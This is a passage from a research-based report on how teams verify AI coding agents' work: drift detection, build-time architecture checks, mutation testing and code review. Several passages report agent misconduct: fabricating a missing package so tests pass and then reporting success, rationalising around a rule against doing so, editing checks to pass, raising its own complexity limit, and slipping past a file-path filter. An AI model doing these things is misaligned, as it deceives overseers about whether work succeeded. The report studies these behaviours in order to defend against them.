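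An agent could look further, for instance by reading logs or connecting to a server. But if one of its tools fails without an error, the agent may report drift that isn't there or miss drift that is. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that tests whether a server is reachable. If the network has given that server's old address to another machine, the tool contacts the wrong machine and reports that the server is reachable.

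The RIVA system uses two agents. One goes through the specification and decides which property to check. The other writes a command to check it, runs the command and records the result. The first agent can't reach a conclusion until a set number of different tools have tested the same property, on the assumption that two different tools are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

The researchers tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud incidents from Microsoft Research. The agents had to detect a fault, locate it or explain its cause. In some runs, the researchers broke a tool so that it returned an empty result without an error message. They compared RIVA with a single agent running on the same model, gpt-oss-120b, and repeated each task five times. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

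| Tools | Single agent | RIVA, one tool per property | RIVA, two tools per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| All working | 28.0 | 27.7 | 43.8 |
| Logs come back empty | 25.9 | 24.8 | 46.7 |
| Performance metrics come back empty | 28.6 | 29.0 | 53.3 |

Requiring a second tool clearly helped, but the results are weaker evidence about unreliable tools than the paper suggests. On average, the broken tools hardly affected the single agent, so RIVA had little lost performance to recover. RIVA with two tools did better when one was broken than when all of them worked, which may be partly chance, but its success rate on the harder task of locating a fault fell from 40 to 20 percent.

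Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of RIVA's improvement with working tools to dividing the work between two agents. But the version that required only one tool per property also had two agents and did no better than the single agent, so the second check seems to matter more. When three tools were required, RIVA solved nothing, because AIOpsLab didn't offer enough different ways to check a property and the agents kept looking until they ran out of steps.

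None of these tasks asked an agent to compare Terraform files with running infrastructure, so RIVA's ability to detect that kind of drift is untested. An empty result is also easier to distrust than a believable wrong one, like the reply from the wrong server. Abuzakuk and colleagues say they need a benchmark closer to real deployments. Still, checking one tool's output against another's would have helped Grigorev, because Terraform's plan implied that his platform didn't exist and AWS's command-line tool would have shown that it did.

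### Writing outside changes back into the files

Once a team has found drift, it can change the infrastructure back to match the files or update the files to match the infrastructure. Terraform changes the infrastructure by default. Yang and colleagues built a system called NSync to update the files instead, because engineers often have good reasons to bypass Terraform, such as fixing an outage quickly.

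NSync starts from the requests made to AWS's programming interface, which AWS can log, rather than from the state file. Every change to AWS ends in such a request, whether it comes from Terraform, the website or a script. NSync discards the requests that only read information. A language model labels the rest as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something, and fixed rules cancel out temporary changes, such as a server that someone created and then deleted. An agent then edits the Terraform files to match the remaining changes.

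For example, the log would have recorded the lamp shop's engineer opening a port for the payment provider in December. NSync could then have added the port to the files, so the agent that changed a label in March would not have closed it.

While it works, the agent can request a short report of the remaining differences between the files and the cloud. It can't change the live infrastructure to test its edits. It reviews its own edits and keeps notes on each project for next time.

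Yang and colleagues tested NSync on 372 cases of drift in five public Terraform projects, which ranged from 47 to 1,930 resources. They took most of the changes from AWS's guides to routine maintenance. For each case, they wrote the change into a separate copy of the project's Terraform files and applied it from there, which gave them a correct answer for grading the agent's edits. They compared NSync with an agent that used the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but had only general tools for editing files and running commands.

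| | General agent | NSync |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 49% | 80% |
| At least one of three attempts correct | 71% | 97% |

The paper's abstract gives only the second row, but the first is closer to what a team would experience unless it can reliably pick the correct attempt. Ordinary plans sometimes misled the general agent. A plan treats the files as correct and proposes to undo the outside change, so the agent sometimes concluded that applying the files would fix the drift. In production, that would have reversed the change it was supposed to keep. When the researchers removed NSync's report of differences on one project, NSync's success rate over three attempts fell from 98 to 60 percent, about the same as the general agent's 57 percent.

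A team can partly check NSync's edits by running a new plan, which should import any new resources and change nothing else. But if the agent overlooked a new server, the server would be missing from both the files and the state file, and the plan would not reveal the omission. Yang and colleagues could detect such omissions because they had the correct answer to compare against, which a team doesn't have in real use.

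NSync also assumes that the team wants to keep every change. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some changes should be reversed, but leave identifying them to future work. If an engineer opens a port for an hour of debugging and forgets to close it, NSync would write the open port into the files, and Terraform would then keep it open. The payment provider's port would look much the same in the log. A person therefore still has to review each edit, preferably someone who knows why the change was made.

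The test cases were also simpler than drift caused by several people over many months. Each had fewer than a dozen logged changes on average, and Terraform had made all of them, so the files could always express the correct answer. The model is also old, and a newer one might narrow the gap between the general agent and NSync.

### Do repairs fix the fault?

The files themselves may contain a fault, such as an unencrypted disk, that Terraform will reproduce. Scanners find many of these faults by static analysis, and teams now ask language models to fix them. *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) tested whether the fixes work and whether they introduce new faults.

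He took 70 faulty files from the test suite of Checkov, an open-source scanner. Fifty were Terraform files, and 20 were for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. Each file broke a different target rule. Three models each tried to repair every file in three ways, making 630 runs. A repair counted as a success only if Checkov could read the file, no longer reported the target fault and reported no new kinds of fault.

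In one case, a Terraform file described a server with an unencrypted disk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed the server's public internet address but left the disk unencrypted. The result was valid and looked like a security improvement, so a hurried reviewer might have approved it. After Checkov reported the remaining fault, the model encrypted the disk.

These are the success rates for the Terraform files:

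| Model | Asked to fix the security fault | Told which rule the file broke | Also given Checkov's results, with up to two retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

Every repaired Terraform file was valid, so a syntax check alone would have passed them all. Most failed repairs left the original fault in place. New kinds of faults were less common, appearing in 0 to 12 percent of repairs, depending on the model and method. The Kubernetes files were easier to repair. Both Claude models repaired all 20 with every method, and Llama repaired 45 percent with the simple request and 100 percent with feedback.

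The low scores in the first column somewhat understate the models' ability, because the simple request didn't specify which fault to fix, and many of the files had several. More surprisingly, naming the rule made the Terraform results worse. Chauhan suggests that the models focused too narrowly on one resource and missed others with the same fault. These prompts also required the model to return the whole file inside a JSON structure, which may have caused further errors.

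The benefit of feedback is large, but the study can't separate it from the benefit of extra attempts, because no group retried without seeing Checkov's results. Checkov also supplied the feedback and graded the final answer, so the scores measure how well a model can satisfy Checkov. A second scanner might have found faults that Checkov missed. The test for new faults could also miss another instance of an existing fault. If a file already had one unencrypted disk and the repair added another, Checkov would report the same rule as before, and the repair could still pass.

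Chauhan didn't deploy any of the repaired files or run a plan on them, and this matters most for files that describe infrastructure already in use. AWS can't turn on encryption for an existing database of the kind the lamp shop uses. If an agent adds the setting to the shop's files, Checkov will report that the fault is gone, and Terraform will plan to delete the database and create an empty, encrypted one. The shop's rule against deleting databases would stop that plan. The team could then make an encrypted copy of the data and switch to it.

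## Which build-time checks can keep a program's structure intact?

Software can check a program's structure by reading its source code, much as it can check a Terraform plan before a company's servers change. A file usually has to name the other parts of the program it uses, so a tool can collect those names, compare them with the team's design and fail the build if a change breaks a rule.

Build-time checks on program structure are older than coding agents. *A Dependency Constraint Language* (2009) describes a checker that can run in every build or overnight. In *Building Evolutionary Architectures*, Ford, Parsons and colleagues (2022) call such automated checks "fitness functions" and describe them as more efficient than methods such as manual code reviews and architecture review boards.

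### From a design rule to a failed build

Suppose the lamp shop's program has four modules. "Pages" displays the website, "orders" handles purchases, "pricing" calculates prices, and "database" reads and writes the stored data. The team decides which modules each one may import:

| Module | May import |
|---|---|
| pages | orders, pricing |
| orders | pricing, database |
| pricing | database |
| database | nothing |

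The checker reads the import statements in every file and builds a dependency graph, in which an arrow such as "orders → pricing" means that code in the orders module imports the pricing module. It looks up each arrow in the table. If the table doesn't allow one, the checker prints the file and line and fails the build.

Now the owner asks an agent to make the checkout page tell customers immediately if a discount code has expired. The quickest solution is for the page to look up the discount code in the database itself. The page gives the right answer and the tests pass, but the change adds the arrow "pages → database", so the build fails. The agent can fix this by putting the lookup in "pricing" and calling it from the page. If the team later stores discount codes differently, it won't have to search the website's pages for code that depends on the old format.

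*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) describes how a developer used such rules on an analytics dashboard that agents had built. One rule forbade the code that fetches outside data to import the layer above it. The agent broke the rules a few times and corrected itself after reading the error messages, which the developer had extended to explain the whole design. The agent also sometimes created folders that no rule covered, so the developer had to require every new file to go into a known folder.

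These tools miss some dependencies. Ghimire and Damian cite a benchmark in which ten checkers found, on average, 77 percent of the dependencies in the test code. None of the checkers would detect that the lamp shop's refund program depends on the orders table, because the program reads the table from another repository without importing anything.

### Other structural checks

| Check | What it can catch at the lamp shop | What it can miss |
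|---|---|---|
| Type check | Code that still uses a field called "total" after an agent renamed it | A cap of 20 that means percent in one place and euros in another |
| Cycle detection | "Pricing" starts importing "orders", which already imports "pricing" | A forbidden import that doesn't complete a ring |
| Duplicate detection | A price calculation copied into the checkout page | A short copy, or one that the agent rewrote |
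| Complexity limit | A checkout function that gains a branch with every feature | The same branches spread over many small functions |

A type checker confirms that each value is of the kind the code expects, such as a number or a date. If the team declares "percent" and "euros" as separate types, the checker also rejects code that uses one in place of the other. But this works only where programs share the declarations.

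To find cycles, a checker starts at one module, follows the imports and tests whether they lead back to that module. This requires no written design, so it suits a team that has never agreed on one. The lamp shop doesn't need this check, because the table of allowed imports already makes a cycle impossible.

Duplicate detectors work best on literal copies. When the developer of the dashboard asked an AI model to review its design, the model found three nearly identical files for handling requests, which a duplicate detector might also have caught. It also found a page that reimplemented something two other pages did with shared code, which is much harder to detect by comparing text.

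Complexity limits are easy to add, although ESLint, the developer's code-checking tool, didn't enable them by default. Limits on the length of files and functions led to many useful simplifications, but the website's components also became smaller and passed longer lists of values down a chain. Some of the complexity had only moved, as it had in Chapados and colleagues' experiment, where agents met a complexity limit mostly by cutting up long functions.

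### Old violations and the ratchet

Existing code often breaks a new rule. If the lamp shop's website already has 40 direct imports of the database, a strict check would fail every build until somebody fixed all 40, and the team would probably switch the check off.

A ratchet solves this by accepting the existing violations and rejecting new ones. The checker saves a list of the 40 imports and compares each pull request with it:

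- A pull request that adds one import has 41, so it fails.
- A pull request that removes three has 37, so it passes. The checker deletes those three from the list, and nobody can add them back.
- A pull request that removes one old import and adds a new one still has 40. It fails because the new import isn't on the list. A ratchet that saved only the number 40 would let it pass.

Some of the rules that Ghimire and Damian examined would suit a ratchet. One project told agents not to import MUI, a library of interface components, because the team was removing it. The code had 132 forbidden imports when the team wrote the rule and 74 at the end of the study. A ratchet would have prevented the number from going back up. In another project, pwndbg, the number rose from 30 to 31, and a ratchet would have stopped the increase.

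### Many small increases

A check can reasonably block any increase in forbidden imports. But a new feature may need a little duplication or an extra conditional branch, so a team might allow each pull request a small increase in either.

Suppose the lamp shop has 1,000 duplicated lines on 1 January and lets each pull request add up to 10. This is what happens if every one uses its full allowance:

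| Pull request | Duplicated lines afterwards | Limit of 10 more per change | Limit of 1,050 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,010 | Pass | Pass |
| 5th | 1,050 | Pass | Pass |
| 6th | 1,060 | Pass | Fail |
| 200th | 3,000 | Pass | Fail |

With the per-change limit, duplication triples without failing a build. Measuring against a fixed baseline prevents this. In this example, the build fails if duplication exceeds the 1,000 lines present on 1 January by more than 50. The sixth change fails even though it is no worse than the previous five, which may seem unfair to the person who makes it. That person can make room by removing some older duplication.

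A fixed limit on total duplication becomes stricter as the program grows. The team could instead limit duplication to a percentage of all lines, but then the total could grow along with the code. It is probably better to keep the fixed limit and have a person raise it occasionally, for a stated reason.

The baseline also has to stay fixed when an agent tries to move it. The developer of the dashboard let the agent raise a limit slightly if it judged refactoring unnecessary or impossible, so that the rule would fire again if the code got worse. The agent often raised the complexity limit, though it suggested good refactorings when pressed. The developer later noticed that the error message for this rule, unlike the others, didn't tell the agent to raise the limit only in exceptional cases. But even with better instructions, each increase becomes the starting point for the next, which is also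 how a per-change allowance fails.

In Orlanski and colleagues' benchmark, one function's complexity grew from 13 to 92. It rose at each of the seven steps after the first, by about 11 on average. A fixed limit of 26, twice the starting value, would have failed the build at one of those steps.

### Turning written instructions into checks

Many teams write rules for their agents in files such as AGENTS.md, but an agent can read a rule and still break it. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) presents a tool that turns these rules into checks.

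ContextCov first splits the file into separate instructions and keeps the headings above each one. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to tests of the backend, the part of a program that runs on the server. A language model rewrites each instruction so that it makes sense alone, then sorts it into one of four groups. Claude Code writes a small program to check each instruction in the first three groups. For each instruction in the fourth, it writes review criteria. Developers can read and edit the programs and criteria before using them.

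Sharma illustrates the groups with the instruction file for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor:

| Kind of rule | Example | Method | If the agent breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | Never run "npm run compile" | Intercept the command | Block |
| Code patterns | Leave out unnecessary parentheses | Search the parsed code | Error, with the line |
| Structure | Put new files in one of four subfolders | Check file paths and the dependency graph | Error, with the file |
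| Intent | Don't use another component's storage keys | Ask a language model | Warning only |

Rules about intent produce only warnings because the model's judgment may be wrong. ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules in the other groups strictly. For example, if a file says to use pnpm, a tool for installing JavaScript packages, ContextCov blocks three competing tools everywhere in the project.

Sharma tested the system on 300 issues from 12 open-source Python projects, for which it generated 788 checks. To measure false alarms, Sharma ran the checks on the projects' existing code. The checks flagged 5,435 possible violations, and reviewers judged 83 percent of a random sample of 384 to be correct. Sharma does not report how many violations the checks missed.

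A GPT-5.2 agent then tried to fix the 300 issues with the instruction file alone, with comments from a second language model, or with ContextCov. In the last two cases, it could revise its work up to five times.

| Agent received | Changes with no violations | Issues fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Instructions and a critic's comments | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Instructions and ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% |

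The first column of results favours ContextCov, because the checks that guided the agent also graded it. The critic's 50.3 percent may not be comparable, because it may come from the critic instead of the checks. The paper reports the same figures, 151 clean changes and an average of 1.01 violations or complaints per change, for the critic's grading of its own agent's work. When the critic graded ContextCov's changes, it rated 30.1 percent of them clean, hardly more than the 29.2 percent for the agent with instructions only.

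The second column is more convincing, since the projects' own tests determined whether the agent had fixed an issue. Revising in response to ContextCov raised the success rate by about 4 points, while revising in response to the critic didn't help. So the checks at least don't seem to hinder the agent's work. Most of the gain came from two large projects. In one small project, pylint, the agent fixed three of six issues without the checks and none with them.

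The issues predate today's agents, so Sharma had a language model write the instruction files from each project's documentation and settings. Files that teams write themselves may be vaguer. Each task also produced only one change, so the experiment couldn't test whether enforcement keeps a codebase's structure intact over time.

### When the written rules are wrong

Rules are harder to turn into checks when teams write them informally. In a study published in November 2026, Ghimire and Damian found 357 sentences in instruction files that state a dependency rule, but they could check only about half of them. Some of the rest named parts of the program that the researchers couldn't match to folders.

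Their checker flagged 51 rules as broken on the day they were written, including the 33 confirmed cases described earlier. Most of the other 18 were false alarms because the check didn't match what the rule's author meant, for instance because a separate settings file allowed an exception. The checker also missed violations of 5 of the 40 apparently intact rules the researchers examined. A person should therefore read a generated check before it can block anyone's work.

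The mentions of files and folders were much more accurate, as described earlier, but a few outdated ones can do damage. Suppose the lamp shop's instruction file says that price calculations belong in "shop/pricing", but the team has since moved them to "core/pricing". An agent that follows the file when adding a bulk discount may find the old folder missing and recreate it, so that the program calculates prices in two places. An automatic check based on the outdated sentence would accept this change and reject one that correctly put the discount in "core/pricing".

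Ghimire and Damian warn that this may lead agents to put code in the wrong place, but they didn't test how often it does. They found that half of the outdated mentions became outdated within about 20 days of being written, perhaps because teams were still reorganising their code. Teams corrected 73 percent of the outdated mentions in AGENTS.md files but only 43 percent of those in GitHub Copilot instruction files. Checking the instructions against the code whenever someone edits either one would catch many of these errors early.

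A rule can also describe a goal the code hasn't reached yet. For such a rule, Ghimire and Damian suggest writing down the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. A ratchet's saved list already contains the exceptions, so a team could point its agents to that list.

### Guarding the rules themselves

An agent that can edit a rule or its checker can weaken it, and filters on what an agent may do don't always work. In one of Chapados and colleagues' tests, agents routinely got around a filter that blocked certain words in file paths. On two other benchmarks, using the operating system to isolate the hidden files stopped every attempt. A team should therefore repeat the checks in a separate build that the agent can't change, even if the agent has already run them.

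*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) proposes managing agents' instructions like software that a company installs. Madatha's system, Rel(AI)Build, fingerprints the contents of each approved file and blocks the installation of any file that doesn't match. It also limits which tools each agent may use, blocks some dangerous commands, and prevents a task from moving to its next stage until the required steps are recorded. Ordinary code performs all of these checks because, Madatha argues, one unpredictable component can't reliably control another.

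The system also compares each instruction file with the last version that a person reviewed:

similarity = distinct words found in both versions ÷ distinct words found in either

A similarity below 0.6 fails the build. Suppose a file has 100 distinct words and someone adds the word "not" to a rule. The similarity is 100/101, or 0.99, so the check raises no alarm, although the rule may now mean the opposite. Madatha acknowledges that nobody has tested whether this score predicts changes in an agent's behaviour. The fingerprint changes with any edit, but it can't distinguish a reversed rule from a corrected typo.

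In Madatha's tests, the system caught all 10 files with altered contents, all 15 agents that asked for tools they weren't allowed to use and all 20 forbidden commands or file paths. But Madatha designed these cases to trigger the checks, and warns that the results "carry no information about field effectiveness or developer outcomes". In a single trial project with 26 requirements, the system blocked a merge because one requirement had code but no recorded test. Such records depend on the agent reporting which files it changed for which requirement, so the system may discover an unreported edit only afterwards.

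Madatha also surveyed 10,008 public repositories and found that 58 percent of the agents' instruction and settings files had only one commit, which may be partly because their median age was four months. The survey's main result was that 10.1 percent of configuration files had exact copies in unrelated repositories. This is weak evidence about agents, because about four fifths of the files were GitHub workflows.

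### The case against structural rules

False alarms are the most immediate problem. The developer of the dashboard found that every new set of rules flagged both real and irrelevant problems, and worried that too much feedback could push an agent into overcomplicated refactoring. Sharma argues that a false alarm often exposes an ambiguous instruction, which the team can then make more precise, whereas a missed violation stays in the code. This argument is fair for a rule with few exceptions, such as "pages may not import database", but a false alarm from a vaguer rule may lead an agent to rewrite code that was fine. A reasonable compromise, which the developer adopted, is to let the agent ignore such a rule if it gives a reason in the code. These exceptions turned out to be a good place to start a review.

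An agent can also obey a rule without achieving its purpose. If "pages" may not import "database", an agent could add a function to "orders" that runs any database query a page sends it. The dependency graph would show no violation, but the page would still depend on the layout of the tables. According to an article on InfoQ, a software news site, architecture normally decays this way, through reasonable changes that pass every written rule.

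The article suggests adding checks that rely on an AI model's judgment, and the dashboard offers some support for this. Its AI design review, run after most of the code was finished, explained why a small change to the date selector had affected more than 40 files. The automatic rules had not prevented this. But a second review found a problem the first had missed, so the same code might pass one day and fail the next. AI reviews are therefore better suited to periodic inspections or warnings than to blocking a merge.

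Finally, a team may enforce a design before it knows whether the design is good. If the lamp shop starts selling to hotels at negotiated prices, "pricing" may need a customer's past orders, which the table forbids it to use. An agent might then copy the order history into "pricing" to satisfy the check. The team can avoid this by building a few features before it enforces the design. The dashboard's developer added the import rules about halfway through, when the folders were already somewhat messy, and the agent used the rules to tidy them.

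Rules can also change later, as long as somebody decides they should. A focus group of 22 practitioners and researchers broadly agreed that writing such rules should remain a human task (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026, *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*). If the table of allowed imports is a file in the repository, an agent can propose a new entry in a pull request, and a person can approve or reject it.

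### Does enforcement reduce drift in the long run?

No study has shown that build-time checks keep a program's structure intact when agents write the code. The closest evidence is from Chapados and colleagues, whose complexity reports kept erosion very low, while prompts alone had only slowed the decline. But each program had at most eight steps, and the agents received the reports as advice, so a poor result did not fail the build.

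The field evidence concerns written rules, whether or not anyone enforces them. *A Few Pages of Markdown*, which found a smaller rise in complexity in projects with committed AI configuration, would count an empty template the same as carefully maintained rules. It also classified projects by the files they had at the end of the period, so some teams may have written their rules only after complexity had risen.

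Ghimire and Damian cite a 2017 study, from before coding agents, in which developers ran a check of architectural rules in their automated builds and fixed the violations it found before each release. They did better than the industrial teams mentioned earlier, which left most of their detected violations in place for months. But the study only shows that developers fixed what the check reported, and the check would not have reported a copied price calculation that broke no import rule.

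## How much do passing tests and code review prove?

A program can satisfy every structural rule and still charge the wrong price. Teams mostly rely on tests and code review to catch such mistakes.

A passing test shows that the program met one condition, with the test's inputs, on the machine where it ran. When the lamp shop's test orders a 40-euro lamp with a 10% discount code and gets a total of 36 euros, the team knows that this order works. The team still doesn't know what happens with an expired code or a basket of three lamps, or whether the refund program will return the right amount.

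### A test that is always green

The amount of evidence also depends on how strict the condition is. Here is a function that applies the shop's discount, with the cap of 20 percent:

```
def discounted(price, percent):
    if percent > 20:
        percent = 20
    return price * (100 - percent) / 100
```

Suppose the agent tests this function with a 10 percent discount code and a 50 percent one, and only checks that both prices are above zero. The two cases together run every line, so a coverage report, which measures the share of lines that tests run, would show 100 percent. But the test would pass for almost any version of the function.

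Mutation testing exposes this weakness. A tool makes copies of the program, plants one small fault in each, and runs the tests on every copy. If the tests still pass, they can't tell the faulty version from the original. These are the results for a 40-euro lamp and three possible tests:

| Planted fault | Price with 10% code | Price with 50% code | Test: both above 0 | Test: 10% gives 36 | Test: 10% gives 36 and 50% gives 32 |
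|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 32 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Adds the discount to the price | 44 | 48 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Ignores the discount | 40 | 40 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Has no cap | 36 | 20 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Has a cap of 25 | 36 | 30 | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The weak test catches none of the four faults. Checking for exactly 36 euros catches two, and adding the 50 percent code catches all four.

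A perfect score isn't always possible, because some planted changes don't affect what the program does. If a function caps a percentage at 20 and the tool replaces "percent > 20" with "percent >= 20", the only difference is that the function now changes 20 to 20, which no test could detect. Mutation testing is also slow, because the tool reruns the tests for every fault. A team with a large program might plant faults only in the lines that a pull request changes.

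Real projects sometimes accept changes with tests that would pass even if the change hadn't worked. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' changes that were meant to make programs faster. In 17 of 28 merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they gave no evidence of a speedup. Those tests weren't necessarily faulty, because a faster program should still give the same answers. Only one fix in nine included a test of speed or a similar property. Of the 30 merged fixes the researchers measured, 18 met their standard for a real improvement on the main workload, and 9 brought no significant gain or made performance worse.

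A check that takes less work uses the original bug as the planted fault. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that runs the agent's new tests on the unrepaired code and requires them to fail. This works well for bug fixes but is less informative for new features, because a test that calls a function the old code doesn't have will fail however weak its assertion is.

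### Tests that share the author's mistake

Suppose the lamp shop's owner asks for free shipping on orders over 50 euros, meaning the amount the customer pays. The agent interprets this as the price before any discount. It writes the code that way, then writes a test in which a 55-euro order with a 10% discount code ships free. The customer pays 49.50 euros, so the owner would have charged for shipping. The test passes, and mutation testing could give it a perfect score, because that method checks the tests against the code, not against what the owner wanted.

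Someone who writes tests without seeing the code might read the request differently and expose the misunderstanding. If the tests are also hidden from the agent, as they were in SlopCodeBench, the agent can't tailor its code to the expected answers. But the test writer may misread the request in the same way, especially if it is another copy of the same model. With a rule this ambiguous, it would be safer to ask the owner about the 49.50-euro order.

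Test files that the agent can read but not edit give weaker protection than hidden tests. The agent could still write code that handles only the listed cases, but it can't change the expected answers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by the team that builds the Qwen models, reports that agents sometimes alter a check instead of fixing the code.

Independent tests can also reject good work. OpenAI warns that tests taken from old pull requests may be too strict, because developers wrote them for one particular solution. The Qwen team found tests that required typing errors in the output, and others that checked something unrelated to the task.

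### Would a maintainer accept the change?

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often maintainers would accept solutions that pass the tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark in which agents fix real issues from open-source projects and automated tests grade the result. Four maintainers from three of those projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests by AI models without knowing who had written them, and either accepted each one or requested changes.

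Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only about 68 percent of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a raw rate of 34 percent would become 50 percent. After this adjustment, maintainers would still not have merged roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

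The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't solve the issue, so the tests had missed functional faults.

This doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a pull request after comments. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automated checks. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which probably made the AI changes look better. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

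The closest thing to an update is FrontierCode, a benchmark that Lu and colleagues described in June 2026. More than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and decided which faults would stop them from merging a change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero, and the others earn points for quality. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8 percent on all tasks and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50.

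These scores aren't comparable with METR's result, because the maintainers designed the tasks to be difficult and the scores include solutions that failed the tests. The benchmark comes from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Stronger models have appeared since. Cognition's public leaderboard has moved to version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a guide to an updated edition of the benchmark.

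In one FrontierCode task, Claude Opus 4.8 introduced a fault that ordinary tests can't catch. It had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings of several lines, it used the function for the first line but wrote the rest directly to the error output. The printed text is the same as if every line had gone through the function. But if somebody later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings will go there. The maintainer treated this as a reason to reject the change. It is the same kind of hidden dependence as the lamp shop's copied price calculation, and a test could detect it only if the test's writer had anticipated that later change.

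### Agents that invent a missing package

Tests can also pass because the agent has replaced part of what they are supposed to test. Suppose the lamp shop's payment package is on a private server, and an agent preparing a new machine doesn't have the password. The agent could write a fake package with the same name that marks every charge as paid. The tests would pass, and if the team put that machine into service, the shop would send out lamps without collecting payment.

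*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested how often agents do this in Repo2Run and SetupX, two systems in which an agent sets up the environment a program needs to run. Matter built small programs that each needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to obtain, so if the tests passed, the agent must have cheated.

In almost all of the first runs, the agent tried to install the package, failed, and wrote a fake one. Both systems usually reported success. Repo2Run only checks whether the testing tool can load and list the tests, without running them. SetupX checks much more thoroughly, using additional AI agents to look for problems in the result, but it still passed most of these environments.

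Matter then added a rule to SetupX's prompt forbidding the agent to replace a missing package and telling it to report the problem. The agent still cheated in 15 of 24 runs, compared with all 16 runs without the rule. In one log, the agent noted that the rule forbade a substitute, then decided that making one was "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

To see what would help, Matter built a simpler agent and tried several measures. These are the numbers of runs, out of 16, in which it cheated:

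| Measure | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| Policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| The same, with replacement packages explicitly forbidden | 2 | 0 |
| A direct instruction to stop and not to replace packages | 3 | 0 |
| Direct instruction and reporting tool, with the run ending after a report | 0 | 0 |

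Naming the forbidden behaviour made the largest difference. Having a way to stop also seems to have mattered for Qwen. With only the direct instruction, it cheated in 3 runs and kept working until it hit the step limit in the other 13. None of the measures made either model give up on a program it could set up properly.

The surrounding prompt could undo these gains. Repo2Run reminds its agent after every step to make the tests pass, and Qwen still cheated in 13 of 16 runs there, even with the strongest combination of measures. Qwen never cheated after Matter replaced the prompt and removed the reminder, but he made both changes together, so their effects can't be separated. The samples are also small, as these later tests used only two models and two unobtainable packages. Unlike these test cases, many real setup problems have a solution.

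A team could protect itself by rebuilding the environment from scratch somewhere the agent can't change it, and accepting only packages whose digital fingerprints match the publisher's. The fake payment package would then be missing, and the tests would fail. But if the agent had put the fake in the shop's own repository, the rebuild would include it, and a reviewer would have to notice it.

### How many changes does anyone read?

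Review can catch a misunderstood request or a fake package, but only if somebody reads the change. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a study in which 61.4 percent of agents' pull requests on GitHub had no recorded human review. Some developers may have read the code without leaving a comment, so the share that nobody read is probably lower.

Firms that sell tools for managing or debugging software produce much of the evidence from inside companies. *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), by Faros, whose platform tracks engineering work, covers 22,000 developers in about 4,000 teams. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the later, high-use quarters, the number of pull requests merged without any review was 31.3 percent higher. Part of the rise may reflect a larger number of changes, since merges per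 developer also rose by 16.2 percent.

Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026), which uses newer data covering 12 months, reports that unreviewed merges rose by 76.3 percent. Production incidents per pull request, however, rose by only 14.5 percent, compared with 242.7 percent in the earlier report. A team that began with 2 incidents per 100 pull requests would end at about 2.3 under the newer figure and almost 7 under the earlier one.

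Faros concludes that the quality of individual changes has largely stabilised. That may be true, but many teams were already using AI heavily at the start of the newer 12-month period, so a comparison within that period could leave out damage from earlier adoption. Total incidents per month still rose by 125.4 percent.

Faros has an interest in these findings because it sells products meant to control AI-driven development. Its figures do have the advantage of coming from engineering records rather than people's impressions. But the method only finds correlations with AI use, and a company that adopts AI may also change its staff or release schedule in the same months.

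### Two surveys of engineering leaders

New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems, surveyed 200 technology leaders for *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026). Of these, 62 percent said their teams ship AI-generated code without checking it line by line, and 78 percent reported more incidents. Yet 94 percent rated AI-generated code better than human code at the point of review, according to Faros' article about the survey.

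Those answers could all be accurate. Generated code is often tidy and well named, which, as Faros points out, can make faults harder to spot. But the extra incidents may be partly due to more releases rather than worse code. The report also says that 96 percent of leaders consider observability, New Relic's main product, imperative for managing AI-generated code.

In July and August 2026, Undo, a debugging company, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies with complex, critical software. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81 percent said their organisation had suffered a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Respondents also estimated that 35 percent of AI-generated code reached production before engineers fully understood it.

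The 81 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because one incident in six months is enough for a yes, and a large company may release thousands of changes in that time. Most of these companies probably also had an incident linked to code that a person wrote. The answers also depend on what the leaders count as "linked", which could range from a faulty line of generated code to an engineer who took bad advice from a chatbot.

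Neither the surveys nor Faros' figures link individual changes and their reviews to later failures, so we can't use them to determine how many incidents came from unreviewed code or how many a reviewer would have prevented.

### Amazon's outages in March 2026

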